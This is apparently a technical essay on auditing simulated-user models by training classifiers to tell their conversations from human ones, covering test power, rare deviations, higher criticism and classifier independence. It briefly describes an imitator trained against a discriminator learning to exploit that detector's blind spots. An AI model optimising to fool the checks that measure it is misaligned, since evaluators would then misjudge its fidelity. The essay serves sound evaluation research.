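variance of measured accuracy = average test-set noise + variance of the true accuracy across training runs.

With n test conversations, the test-set noise is at most 1/(4n), so a larger test set reduces it. The remaining noise comes from the training sample, the network's random starting values and the optimisation, and does not depend on the size of the test set.

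For example, suppose that half of all training runs produce a classifier with a true accuracy of 55% and the other half produce one with 51%. With 1,000 test conversations, the power is 0.94 for the 55% classifiers and 0.16 for the 51% classifiers, or 0.55 overall. If every run produced a classifier with the average accuracy, 53%, the power would be 0.60. With 4,000 test conversations, the power would be 0.98 if every run reached 53%, but only 0.68 for the mix, because the 51% classifiers still usually fail to detect the difference.

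To avoid this, the auditor can train several networks and keep the one that does best on a validation set taken from the training data. Reporting the spread across runs, as Lu and colleagues do, also shows how much a result depends on training. But the test sample is still 1,000 conversations if ten runs are scored on the same 1,000.

### What testing through a classifier costs

An auditor could also compare the two samples directly, without training a classifier. Learning to classify individual examples seems harder than deciding whether two groups differ, so training a classifier might waste data. Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman examined whether it does in *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two sample testing*.

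They chose a case in which the best possible power is known. Both groups are normally distributed with the same known covariance (the spread of each measurement and the correlations between them), and only their averages may differ. With n observations per group, d measurements and a small difference Ψ, the best possible power is approximately

Φ( nΨ²/√(8d) − z ).

The classifier test trains Fisher's linear discriminant on half the data and measures its accuracy on the other half. Its power has the same form, but with a smaller constant in front of nΨ²/√d. The test is therefore rate-optimal, meaning that the amount of data it needs scales with d and Ψ as it does for the best test. If the number of measurements increases a hundredfold and Ψ stays the same, both tests need about ten times as many observations. Learning an accurate classifier would take about a hundred times as many, so the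 test can detect a difference while its classifier is still inaccurate.

The constant still matters when data is expensive. The paper's formulas imply that the classifier test has 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, of the best test's signal, which appears too low. The derivation gives the estimated error a variance of 1/(2n), but the average of two error rates, each measured on n/2 observations, has a variance of 1/(4n) at chance. Correcting this raises the factor to 1/√π, or about 0.56, so the classifier test would need about 1.8 times as much data as the best test for the same power.

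In simulations with 20 to 600 measurements per observation, and as many observations per group as measurements, the classifier test's power followed the theoretical optimum but stayed below it. Ramdas and his co-authors conjecture that training on all observations but one, and testing on the one left out, might recover the power lost by splitting the data into training and test sets.

These results cover a linear classifier on data where a linear boundary is the right one. A linear boundary may not be right for conversations, and a test that uses a network can lose far more than a constant factor in power if the network fails to learn the relevant pattern.

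### Comparison with kernel tests

The main alternatives are kernel tests, which use a function called a kernel to score how similar two examples are. The best known uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the average similarity of examples within each group with the average similarity across the groups. If the groups have the same distribution, these averages should match. The full version uses all pairs, so its computing time grows with the square of the sample size, while a linear-time version uses far fewer pairs. The mean embedding (ME) test chooses a few reference points and compares the two groups' average similarity to them.

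Lopez-Paz and Oquab compared their neural-network test with an earlier paper's results for kernel tests on the same six problems. In five, the test had to distinguish between machine learning articles from two categories, and in the sixth, between positive and negative facial expressions. The table gives the power at α = 0.01 over 500 trials, with 138 to 394 test examples.

| Problem | Neural-network classifier | MMD, all pairs | MMD, linear time | ME, optimised |
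|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian inference / deep learning | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 0.95 |
| Bayesian inference / learning theory | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Bayesian inference / neuroscience | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Learning theory / deep learning | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| Learning theory / neuroscience | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| Facial expressions | 0.997 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.998 |

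The classifier matched or beat every kernel test on the articles and did slightly worse on the faces. It also raised fewer false alarms. On two samples from the same category of articles, its false-alarm rate was 0.2%, while the all-pairs MMD test's was 2.2%, above its intended 1%.

These differences were large, however. At α = 0.01 with 138 test examples, a power of 0.99 requires a true accuracy of about 69%. The comparison therefore gives little evidence about which test is better when an imitator is close to human and the best accuracy is 52% or 53%.

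Which test has more power also depends on the kind of difference. Zhou and Yu (2026), in *From Imbalance to Evidence*, compared an MMD test with several classifier tests on simulated data with 200 measurements, some of which had slightly different averages in the two groups. The MMD test did better relative to the classifier tests as the measurements became more correlated, and it beat them in some cases where the difference was spread over many measurements. But on simulated networks where one group had extra links around a few nodes, an MMD test designed for networks had a power of 0.13 to 0.32, while Zhou and Yu's own classifier test had 0.63 to 1.00.

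Kernel tests depend on choosing a suitable measure of similarity beforehand, while a classifier learns which features matter. The classifier works better when the auditor doesn't know how the imitator differs from humans and has enough conversations to train on. A kernel test may be better when there are few conversations and the difference is spread thinly over many features.

### Few human conversations, many rollouts

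Rollouts are cheap, but extra ones improve the test only up to a point.

Suppose the test set contains h human conversations and r rollouts, and the auditor averages the classifier's error rates on the two groups. Near chance, this average has a variance of about

(1/16) · (1/h + 1/r).

More rollouts reduce 1/r but leave 1/h unchanged. The test is as informative as a balanced one with 4hr/(h + r) conversations in total, which is always less than 4h. With 500 human conversations and a true accuracy of 53%, the power is 0.60 with 500 rollouts, 0.71 with 1,000, and 0.82 with 5,000. With unlimited rollouts it is 0.85, the same as in a balanced test with 1,000 human conversations and 1,000 rollouts.

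Using more rollouts than human recordings also brings back the problem of training on unequal groups, in which the classifier learns to label nearly everything "simulated". Lu and colleagues varied the ratio of the two groups in the training set and scored every classifier on the same balanced test set. For recordings from different weeks, the accuracy had a standard deviation of 8.4 percentage points across configurations and runs.

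Zhou and Yu propose a way to use the surplus. Applied to an audit, their procedure has the following steps.

1. The auditor splits the human conversations into two halves, one for training and one for testing, and does the same with the rollouts.
2. The auditor divides the training rollouts into blocks, each about as large as the human training set. With 50 human conversations and 4,950 rollouts for training, there are 99 blocks.
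3. For each block, the auditor trains a classifier on that block and all the human training conversations, then computes a p-value on the full test set.
4. The auditor merges the p-values into one. They aren't independent, because every classifier uses the same human conversations and the same test set. But the blocks are interchangeable, and Zhou and Yu use a merging rule that is valid for p-values with this property.
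5. The auditor swaps the training and test halves and repeats the procedure. The test rejects the null hypothesis if the smaller of the two merged p-values is at most α/3 or the larger is at most 2α/3.

This takes 198 classifiers in the example. Zhou and Yu reduce the computation for large networks by training one network on all the training data in each direction, freezing it, and fitting only a small linear classifier on its output for each block.

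The test data were records of Bitcoin transactions, each a small network of linked accounts. The scarce group contained 100 suspicious networks, and the number of legitimate ones varied. The table gives the power at α = 0.05 over 1,000 repetitions. The weighted classifier counts errors on the scarce group more heavily during training.

| Legitimate networks | Ordinary classifier test | Weighted classifier test | MMD for networks | Zhou and Yu's test |
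|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 900 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| 1,900 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| 4,900 | 0.03 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| 9,900 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.91 |

The ordinary test became almost useless as the larger group grew. Weighting helped but made little use of the extra data. Zhou and Yu's test kept improving because each block gave it another classifier trained on balanced data. They also compared it with a classifier trained on duplicated copies of the scarce examples, which reached 0.53 with 9,900 legitimate networks. None of these comparisons includes the simplest remedy, discarding the surplus and running an ordinary balanced test.

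Adding examples from the scarce group still raised power much more than adding the same number from the plentiful one. With 400 legitimate networks, doubling the suspicious ones from 100 to 200 raised the power of Zhou and Yu's test from 0.44 to 0.81. A similar gain from adding only legitimate networks required between 1,500 and 4,500 more of them. If audits of simulated users behave similarly, 100 additional human conversations could raise power as much as thousands of additional rollouts.

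The method's false-alarm guarantee holds only as both groups grow large. In simulations with 100 examples in one group and 19,900 in the other, it falsely detected a difference in up to 7.4% of runs, against a nominal rate of 5%. On the Bitcoin data, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 4.5%. An auditor can easily measure this rate by repeatedly drawing 100 rollouts at random, treating them as the human sample, and comparing them with the remaining rollouts.

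## Detecting rare deviations

Suppose a simulated user behaves exactly like a human in 999 of 1,000 conversations. In the remaining one, it does something no human does, such as answering its own question as if it were the assistant. Its deviation rate, ε, is 0.001.

Let P be the distribution of human conversations and C the distribution of deviant ones. The imitator's distribution is

Q = (1 − ε)P + εC.

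For any set A of conversations, the gap Q(A) − P(A) equals ε(C(A) − P(A)), which is at most ε. The set of deviant conversations reaches that maximum because humans never produce one. The total variation distance between P and Q is therefore ε, and the best possible accuracy is ½ + ε/2. For ε = 0.001, this is 50.05%. The classifier that achieves it labels deviant conversations "simulated" and everything else "human", so it labels every demonstration correctly but mislabels 999 in 1,000 rollouts.

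### The cost of measuring accuracy

With an advantage of ε/2, the power formula gives the number of test conversations needed for 80% power at α = 0.05:

n ≈ (2.49/ε)² ≈ 6.2/ε².

For ε = 0.001, that is 6.2 million conversations, half of them human. The collection that Gul and colleagues used to build UserLM-2.0 had about 200,000.

The binomial test needs most of these conversations because it assumes that a coin flip decides whether each test conversation is a rollout or a demonstration. Under that assumption, the number of correct labels varies even if the classifier calls every conversation "human". An auditor can remove this variation by making the two groups exactly equal in size, but the binomial threshold still allows for it, so the test still needs about 2.8 million conversations.

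### Counting flagged conversations

A better test for rare deviations uses only the conversations that the classifier rates as almost certainly simulated. The auditor flags these and counts the flags in each group. If the groups are equal in size and the null hypothesis is true, each flagged conversation is equally likely to come from either group. If five conversations are flagged and all are the imitator's, the p-value is (½)⁵ = 1/32, or about 0.03. With four, it is 1/16, which is not significant at the 5% level.

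The number of deviations among m test rollouts is approximately Poisson with mean mε, and it is at least five with probability 0.8 when mε is about 6.7. The auditor therefore needs about 6.7/ε test rollouts and as many demonstrations, or 6,700 of each for ε = 0.001. The table gives the total number of test conversations, human and simulated, needed for 80% power.

| Deviation rate | Best accuracy | Accuracy test | Counting flags |
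|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50.5% | 62,000 | 1,340 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50.05% | 6.2 million | 13,400 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50.005% | 620 million | 134,000 |

A test based on accuracy loses only a constant factor when a difference is spread over many measurements, as in the analysis by Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman. For rare deviations, the loss grows without limit as the deviation rate ε falls.

The auditor needs demonstrations to show that humans don't do what the test flagged. If the behavior appears in none of 3,000 human conversations, the auditor can reject a human rate of 0.001 or more at the 5% level, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is just under 0.05. Even with unlimited rollouts, the test therefore needs about 3/ε demonstrations to detect a deviation that the imitator produces at rate ε. If the auditor already knows that no human could produce the deviation, one occurrence in the rollouts proves that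 the imitator differs from humans, and 1,600 rollouts have an 80% chance of containing one at ε = 0.001.

In *Supervised Contamination Detection, with Flow Cytometry Application*, Gaucher, Blanchard and Chazal (2024) find the same contrast in the problem of detecting a few abnormal cells in a blood sample. They first assume that the distributions of normal and abnormal cells are known. If abnormal cells resemble some of the normal ones, the smallest detectable share of abnormal cells shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of cells. If abnormal cells fall where normal ones almost never do, that share shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and the test can reject as soon as one cell appears there.

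When the classifier flags only a few examples, the auditor should use exact probabilities. A normal approximation to the class-wise error rates would reject the null hypothesis on three flags on the imitator's side and none on the human side, although the exact p-value is 1/8. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) describes a classifier that flags the same small number of examples on average, however large the samples become. With such a classifier, a normal approximation raises too many false alarms. If each group averages 0.15 flags, for example, a single extra flag on the imitator's side is enough to reject, and this happens in about 12% of audits.

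### A limit on every test

No test can improve much on the 1/ε rate. Suppose the auditor has n rollouts in all, including those used for training. A rollout from Q is equivalent to a two-stage draw: with probability 1 − ε it comes from P, and with probability ε from C. With probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, all n rollouts come from P. In that case the auditor's data have exactly the distribution they would have under the null hypothesis, so the test rejects with probability at most α. In every other case it rejects with probability at most 1. Therefore

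power ≤ α(1 − ε)ⁿ + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ α + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

The proof makes no assumption about the classifier or the test statistic, and it allows infinitely many demonstrations. It also holds if humans sometimes do what the imitator does when it deviates.

If an imitator deviates with probability 1 in 10,000 per rollout, a sample of 10,000 rollouts has a 37% chance of containing no deviation. Any test at α = 0.05 then has power of at most 0.65. If the deviation rate is one in a million, the same sample size gives power of at most 0.06, barely above the significance level.

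By the tighter bound, 80% power at α = 0.05 requires at least 1.56/ε rollouts. Counting flags takes 6.7/ε test rollouts, about four times as many, so it is close to this minimum if the classifier has learned what to flag.

*Multiclass Classification with Rare Useful Features* (2026) uses a similar argument to limit how accurate any classifier can be. If data with a useful signal has almost the same distribution as data without it, no classifier can be much more accurate than random guessing.

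### Learning what to flag

A new classifier usually has to learn what to flag from the training half of the data, where deviations are as rare as in the test half. At ε = 0.001, a training set with 6,700 simulated rollouts contains about seven deviations. The labels don't identify them, because the other rollouts are also labelled "simulated".

Suppose every deviation contains the same odd phrase, and the classifier has to find it among 10,000 other phrases that each occur in seven training conversations. By chance, about 78 of those would occur only in rollouts, so the odd phrase wouldn't stand out. If each phrase occurred in 20 conversations, the expected number would fall to 0.01, but collecting 20 deviations would take about 20,000 training rollouts.

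Rare deviations are harder to detect when humans sometimes produce the same kind of conversation. Suppose the imitator deviates in a fraction ε of its conversations, and the classifier's score is the probability that the imitator produced a given conversation. On balanced data, an ideal classifier gives an ordinary conversation a score of (1 − ε)/(2 − ε), which is 0.49975 for ε = 0.001. It gives a score of 1 to a conversation that no human would produce. But if humans do produce that kind of conversation, 100 times less often than the imitator does when it deviates, the ideal score is only 0.524. Learning such a small difference from so few examples barely reduces the training loss.

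Particle physicists have studied this learning problem in detail. They search for a few collisions that produced an unknown particle among a very large number of ordinary ones, and they have no labelled examples. *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* (2026) describes their solution, weak supervision. They train a classifier to separate two mixed samples, one with a larger share of the unusual collisions. If the ordinary collisions have the same distribution in both samples, the samples differ only in that share, so the classifier learns to recognise the unusual collisions.

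An audit compares demonstrations with rollouts in the same way, but the assumption about ordinary examples usually fails because an imitator's ordinary conversations tend to differ slightly from human ones, perhaps in length or punctuation. A classifier gains far more accuracy from these differences than from an event that occurs once in 1,000 conversations.

Physicists try to remove such differences before training. In *Full-event anomaly detection for new physics searches at the Electron-Ion Collider* (2026), the two training samples have matching distributions of reconstructed particle mass, so that the classifier can't separate them by mass alone. An auditor can similarly match conversations by starting context and length, but matching on length hides any deviation that shows up as unusual length.

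The amount of training data needed may grow much faster than 1/ε. Physicists measure signal strength as S/√B, where S is the number of unusual events and B the number of ordinary ones. Selecting the events with the highest classifier scores increases this ratio by a factor that depends on how well the classifier has learned. *Back To The Roots* (2023) found that for a given initial S/√B, the best achievable factor was largely independent of B.

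For an audit with n training rollouts, S/√B is about ε√n, so if the same pattern holds, the training set has to grow as 1/ε² for the classifier to learn equally well. In *Weakly supervised anomaly detection with event-level variables* (2025), a classifier raised signals from an initial strength of 2 or less to above 5, the usual threshold for claiming a discovery. At ε = 0.001, an initial strength of 2 would take four million training rollouts. Training would then use up the rollouts saved by counting flags.

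Results from particle collisions are only a rough guide to detecting deviations in conversations, and much depends on how distinctive the deviation is. The classifiers in *Back To The Roots* needed less than half as many unusual events to reach the same improvement when they received a richer set of measurements. *Searching for dark jets with displaced vertices using weakly supervised machine learning* (2023) tested classifiers on signals of different rarity, using about 48,000 training examples per classifier when the signal's share was 0.5%. Performance fell as the signal became rarer but was still very strong at 0.1%.

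Using labelled examples of deviations avoids most of this difficulty. Later in their work, Gaucher and colleagues drop the assumption that the distributions are known and learn them from labelled normal and abnormal cells. They divide the space of measurements into bins and look for bins where abnormal cells are much more common. An auditor could write conversations in which the user slips into the assistant's role, or collect such slips from an earlier version of the imitator, and train a detector on them. But the flag test would then have little power against kinds of deviation the auditor hadn't thought of.

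### Behaviour that humans also show

Many deviations are differences in frequency. For example, an imitator may repeat a question word for word slightly more often than people do. The auditor then compares two rates, and the sample size needed depends heavily on how common the behaviour is among humans. In each row of the table, the imitator's rate is 0.1 percentage points higher than the human rate. The last column gives the number of test conversations needed in each group for 80% power at α = 0.05, if the classifier recognises the behaviour perfectly.

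| Human rate | Imitator's rate | Conversations per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 6,700 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 18,500 |
| 1% | 1.1% | 128,000 |
| 10% | 10.1% | 1.1 million |
| 50% | 50.1% | 3.1 million |

A classifier that used only this behaviour could reach at most 50.05% accuracy in every row, so the total variation distance alone doesn't determine how hard a difference is to detect. In the last row, the flag test needs 6.2 million conversations in total, as many as the accuracy test needs in every row. Accuracy is an inefficient statistic for rare behaviour because it is as noisy as the measured rate of a behaviour that occurs half the time.

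The gap is larger for messages that convey no part of the task, which made up 6.9% of human messages and 4.3% of UserLM-2.0's. If messages were independent, comparing the two rates would need about 970 messages per group to reach 80% power. A test based on accuracy would need about 4,600.

Gaucher and colleagues' formula gives the corresponding result when the auditor knows the human rate exactly. If humans show a behaviour at rate h, the smallest deviation rate that n rollouts can detect with 80% power is about 2.49 · √(h / ((1 − h)n)). With h = 1% and n = 62,000, the rate is 0.001. Knowing the human rate removes the need for a human sample and roughly halves the number of rollouts needed.

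The same calculation shows how false flags increase the number of conversations an audit needs. Suppose a classifier flags half of all deviations and 1% of ordinary conversations. At ε = 0.001, the auditor needs about 520,000 conversations per group. If the classifier flags only 0.01% of ordinary conversations, about 20,000 are enough. Reducing false flags is therefore often worthwhile even if the classifier misses more deviations.

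### Choosing the cutoff

The auditor can reduce false flags by raising the score at which a conversation counts as "simulated". In an experiment by Michel and Näf, each example was a list of 12 numbers. One group followed a normal distribution, and the other followed the same distribution except that 1% of its examples came from a separate cluster. They scored 10,000 examples from each group with a random forest.

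At the usual cutoff of 0.5, the forest labelled 4,850 of the contaminated group and 4,879 of the clean group as contaminated (p = 0.65). At a cutoff of 0.7, it flagged 75 of the contaminated group and 13 of the clean group (p = 0.0009). Accuracy at the higher cutoff was only 50.3%, which would not be significant in a binomial test.

The lower cutoff failed because ordinary examples scored close to 0.5, falling above or below it almost at random. Even an ideal classifier can have this problem. Suppose the imitator also opens with a greeting in 50.001% of conversations, against 49.999% for humans. The most accurate classifier then uses the greeting to label about half of all ordinary conversations "simulated", so the rare deviations make up only a tiny fraction of the conversations it flags. With a cutoff close to 1, it flags only the deviations.

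Michel and Näf avoid the false alarms that come from picking the best of several cutoffs on the test data. Their method considers all cutoffs at once and corrects for the search. It gives a lower bound on the total variation distance that, for large samples, exceeds the true value with probability at most α. They prove that its ability to detect small distances improves with the sample size at the same rate as if the best cutoff were known. In their experiment, the true distance was about 0.0097, which is 1% of the distance between the cluster and the ordinary distribution. Their bound was 0.0022, while a bound based on a cutoff of 0.5 was zero.

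Physicists often choose cutoffs in advance. *Weakly supervised anomaly detection for resonant new physics* (2025), a search with the ATLAS detector, uses two cutoffs, which keep the top-scoring 10% and 2% of events. A cut that keeps a share s of the S unusual events and a share b of the B ordinary ones multiplies S/√B by s/√b. If it keeps half of the unusual events and 1% of the ordinary ones, the factor is 0.5/0.1 = 5. A stricter cut can give a larger factor, but eventually too few events remain for a reliable analysis.

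### Higher criticism

Higher criticism combines the evidence from all cutoffs into one number. The statistician John Tukey illustrated the idea with a researcher who runs 250 tests and finds 11 significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 12.5 expected by chance. *Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) extends the comparison from the 5% level to all levels.

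In an audit, the auditor first gives each test rollout its own p-value, the share of held-out demonstrations with a score at least as high. If the rollouts come from the human distribution, about 5% of these p-values are below 0.05, about 1% are below 0.01, and so on. For each level t, the auditor computes

√n · (share of p-values at or below t − t) / √(t(1 − t)),

which is the excess of small p-values in standard errors. The higher criticism statistic is the largest of these values over a range of t, usually up to ½.

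*Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (Donoho and Jin, 2014) gives an example with a million scores, each from a standard normal distribution, except that one in 1,000 comes from a normal distribution with its mean shifted up by 2. The higher criticism statistic's values in 100 simulations with the shifted scores were well separated from its values in 100 simulations without them.

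The average of all the scores would be only 2 standard errors above its expected value. Counting scores above 0 gives an excess of about 1 standard error, counting those above 2 gives 3.2, and above 3.5 gives 4.4. Shifted scores are most common around 2, but the best cutoff is well above that because ordinary scores become rare faster than shifted ones as the cutoff rises. For weak signals in very large samples, the 2004 paper shows that the most informative cutoff is twice the shift.

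Searching over levels raises the threshold for significance. Donoho and Jin found by simulation that, with 125,000 p-values, the statistic has to exceed 4.75 to be significant at the 5% level. A version that ignores p-values below 1/n only has to exceed 3.3, because one extreme p-value can no longer dominate the result.

The 2004 paper also shows when detection is impossible. If the number of deviations is much smaller than √n, they are too few to show up in any average over all the conversations. Detection then depends on how far the deviant scores lie from the ordinary ones. Among a million scores, 32 deviations must be shifted by about 2.6 standard deviations to be detectable. Below this boundary all methods fail, and above it higher criticism succeeds without needing the rate of deviations or the size of the shift as inputs. These results are for very large samples, so the figures are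 approximate. A test that uses only the most extreme score does as well when there are 32 deviations or fewer, but it needs larger shifts when there are more.

Standard higher criticism assumes independent p-values, but in an audit all the p-values depend on the same human sample. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that this dependence invalidates Fisher's method, a classical way to combine p-values. *Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) notes the same limitation for bounds based on higher criticism and develops an alternative for such p-values, which gives a lower bound on the number of outliers in any part of the test set. An auditor who wants only a yes-or-no answer can use a permutation test.

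The size of the human sample also limits how far into the tail the test can detect deviations. With 1,000 demonstrations, an auditor can't tell whether a score higher than all of them is a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-million event among humans. Arias-Castro et al. (2018), in *Detection of Sparse Mixtures*, found that when extreme values are fairly common, as in power-law distributions, higher criticism misses some detectable deviations. A scan statistic, which searches for intervals containing unusually many observations, still detects them.

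Higher criticism can also be used without a classifier. *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables* (Donoho and Kipnis, 2020) compares how often each of many categories occurs in two samples, when only a few categories may differ. With words as the categories, the test computes an exact binomial p-value for each word and combines the p-values with higher criticism. Authors often differ in their use of a few words, and Donoho and Kipnis point out that no one knows in advance which words those will be. An auditor could apply the test to all 4,000 conversations because it needs no training set. But the auditor would have to count the conversations that contain a word, not the word's occurrences. The test would also miss deviations made of ordinary words in an unusual order.

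### Behaviour that the imitator omits

An imitator may also never do something that humans occasionally do. For example, one human user in 1,000 might give up in anger, while the simulated user never does.

The limit on any test's power now depends on the number of human conversations, h. If humans show the omitted behaviour at rate ω, a sample of h conversations contains none of it with probability (1 − ω)ʰ. The power is therefore at most α + 1 − (1 − ω)ʰ. With 1,000 conversations, ω = 0.001 and α = 0.05, this bound is 0.68, and more rollouts cannot raise it.

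Extra rollouts reduce the number of sightings needed. With 19 rollouts per demonstration, a single flagged conversation has a 1 in 20 chance of being human under the null hypothesis, so one angry human user and no angry simulated ones give a p-value of 0.05. About 1,600 demonstrations have an 80% chance of containing an angry user, whereas a test with equal groups needs 6,700.

These figures assume that the auditor knows what to look for. The imitator's training data can help with this. A behaviour with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would occur about 200 times in 200,000 training conversations, enough to train a detector. The auditor could then use the detector to compare rollouts with held-out demonstrations rather than the training conversations, which the imitator may have memorised.

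### Long episodes

Small error rates add up over the steps of an episode. If each step deviates independently with probability δ, the deviation rate for an episode of T steps is

ε = 1 − (1 − δ)ᵀ,

which is about Tδ when Tδ is small. With δ = 1/10,000, a simulated user that writes ten messages per conversation deviates in about 0.1% of conversations. An imitator that takes 1,000 steps per episode deviates in 9.5% of episodes.

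Longer episodes reduce the number of rollouts needed but hardly change the total number of steps. In this example, the flag test needs about 6,700 rollouts of ten steps or about 70 rollouts of 1,000 steps, roughly 70,000 steps either way. The number of human episodes needed falls in the same way, although each takes longer to record.

The independence assumption often fails because errors compound under behavioural cloning. A thousand deviant steps may come from a few bad episodes, so the count that matters for the test is the number of episodes with at least one deviation.

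Averaging step scores over an episode dilutes rare deviations. If the classifier scores each step between 0 and 1, one deviant step among 1,000 can change the average by at most 0.001. Using the highest step score avoids this dilution, but one unusual ordinary step can then cause a false flag for the whole episode. A classifier that falsely flags one ordinary step in 10,000 will flag about 9.5% of human episodes with 1,000 steps, if its errors are independent across steps. The cutoff for a single step therefore has to be stricter for longer episodes.

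### Sampling where deviations are likelier

An auditor can raise the deviation rate in the sample by choosing the contexts in which the imitator runs. Suppose there are 100 equally common types of task, and all the deviations occur in one of them. An overall rate of 0.001 is then a rate of 0.1 within that type. If the auditor samples only that type, the flag test needs about 67 test rollouts instead of 6,700, along with about 67 demonstrations of the same type.

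The benefit for training is even larger. If learning depends on ε√n, as the physics results suggest, raising ε by a factor of 100 reduces the training data needed by a factor of 10,000. For example, reaching a signal strength ε√n of 2 would take 400 rollouts at ε = 0.1, instead of four million at ε = 0.001.

Targeting saves human data when the auditor can record new people doing the relevant type of task, because they then need 67 new conversations instead of 6,700. It doesn't get more evidence from an existing collection, since 3,000 human conversations contain only about 30 of the relevant type with or without targeting.

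The comparison stays valid as long as the auditor gives humans and the imitator the same contexts and chooses them without looking at the test results. The measured rate applies only to those contexts. To estimate the overall rate, the auditor multiplies the measured rate by the contexts' share of ordinary use, so a rate of 10% in 1% of tasks contributes 0.1 percentage points to the overall rate.

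If the auditor chooses the wrong contexts and the deviations are all in the other 99 types of task, the test has no more power than its significance level. The auditor can limit this risk by drawing half the rollouts from suspected contexts and half at random, which at worst doubles the total needed to get the same number of random rollouts.

Choosing contexts requires some knowledge of how the imitator might fail. Physicists use similar knowledge to search for a new particle within a narrow range of masses, where its collisions would be concentrated. For an imitator trained by behavioural cloning, likely places to look for failures are tasks and situations that its demonstrations seldom covered.

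The auditor can also search in stages for contexts where the imitator may deviate. Donoho and Jin's 2014 review mentions work on adaptive sampling, which alternates between collecting data and analysing it. In the example with 100 types of task, a first round of 50 rollouts per type would contain about five deviations, all in the same type. An auditor who recognised them could then generate 500 new rollouts of that type and compare them with 50 demonstrations. If none of the demonstrations were flagged, 32 flagged rollouts would be enough for significance at the 5% level, and the auditor could expect about 50. The final test would have to exclude the first-round rollouts because they were used to choose the context.

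## What makes a classifier fresh and independent

The power calculations assume a fresh classifier, which has to meet four conditions:

- The classifier starts from weights that played no part in training the imitator.
- Its simulated examples come from the current version of the imitator under audit.
- Its human examples come from people whose conversations the imitator never saw.
- Its verdict hasn't influenced the imitator, either as a reward or through the developer's choices.

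Failing any of these conditions tends to lower the classifier's accuracy, which makes the imitator look more human than it is. A flawed audit that still separates humans from the imitator on held-out conversations with matched contexts has therefore found a real difference, but the flaw may be the reason if it finds none.

### Starting from new weights

The training discriminator is a poor choice for the audit, even though it is already available and has learned the imitator's early faults. Adversarial training rewarded the imitator for causing the errors that discriminator still makes. UserLM-2.0 was trained with rewards from one discriminator, and a new one could still easily tell its output from that of humans.

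An auditor could also keep the old weights and train them further on new rollouts. This may work, but a network trained for a whole run on cues the imitator has since removed may be slow to learn others. Training a new classifier from scratch avoids this risk and usually takes little compute compared with training the imitator.

For text, training a classifier "from scratch" seldom means starting from random weights. Zhu and colleagues build each of their discriminators on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open language model, and Meshi and colleagues fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. A general-purpose model is a fair starting point because the imitator never trained against it. The classifier is less independent when the imitator comes from the same model family, as the fine-tuned simulator of Meshi and colleagues does. It might then share the imitator's gaps and miss its errors.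 Running an unrelated classifier, even a very simple one, is an easy way to check for this.

### Training on the current imitator

Meshi and colleagues show what happens when a classifier learns from the wrong imitator. They collected 4,146 conversations in which 897 paid participants shopped for clothes with an AI recommender. About a fifth of the shopping tasks went to a recommender that they had deliberately made unhelpful. They then built three simulated shoppers on Google's Gemini models:

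- The prompted simulator follows written instructions, including one that real users are usually not verbose.
- The in-context simulator also receives the three human conversations most similar to the current one, as examples to follow.
- The fine-tuned simulator trained on the human conversations to predict each shopper's next message.

Together the simulators produced 3,549 conversations. Meshi and colleagues mixed these with the human ones, fine-tuned a discriminator on 80% of the mixture and tested it on the rest. It reached an accuracy of 0.99.

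Before any fine-tuning, the same model had an accuracy of 0.57, working only from a prompt that described how humans and simulators tend to write. Humans supplied 54% of the conversations, so labelling everything "human" would have done almost as well. The untrained model met all four conditions, since it had no connection with any of the simulators, but it was bad at the task. A cruder classifier, which used only the single words and two-word sequences in each conversation, reached 0.92 after training. Word choice alone was enough to identify most of the simulators, and the prompt's list of typos, slang and changes of mind was a poor guide to it.

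Meshi and colleagues then trained a discriminator on one simulator and tested it on another. The table gives the results. The last two columns cover only the simulated conversations in the test set. They show the share that the discriminator labelled "simulated" (its specificity) and the average probability it gave them of being human.

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Share caught | Mean "human" score |
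|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Prompted | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Prompted | Fine-tuned | 0.476 | 0.041 | 0.963 |
| Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Fine-tuned | Prompted | 0.978 | 0.964 | 0.036 |

An auditor who tested the fine-tuned simulator with the discriminator trained on the prompted one would have measured below-chance accuracy, which gives a lower bound of zero on the total variation distance. A discriminator trained on the fine-tuned simulator made no errors, so the actual distance is close to 1.

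The likely reason is that a classifier stops learning new cues once it can separate its training data perfectly. The prompted simulator has crude faults, and a network that detects them can reach near-zero training loss without learning subtler cues. The fine-tuned simulator lacks those crude faults, so the network confidently labels its conversations human. A classifier trained on the fine-tuned simulator has to learn the subtler cues, and these were enough to catch 96% of the prompted simulator's conversations.

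The same risk applies to a classifier left over from an earlier version of an imitator, or to a general detector of machine-written text. The auditor's simulated examples should all come from the version under audit, because the auditor only needs to know about present faults. Gul and colleagues draw half of their simulated examples from older conversations because they use their discriminator for training, and one that stopped detecting old faults might let the imitator return to them.

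#### The human baseline in the same study

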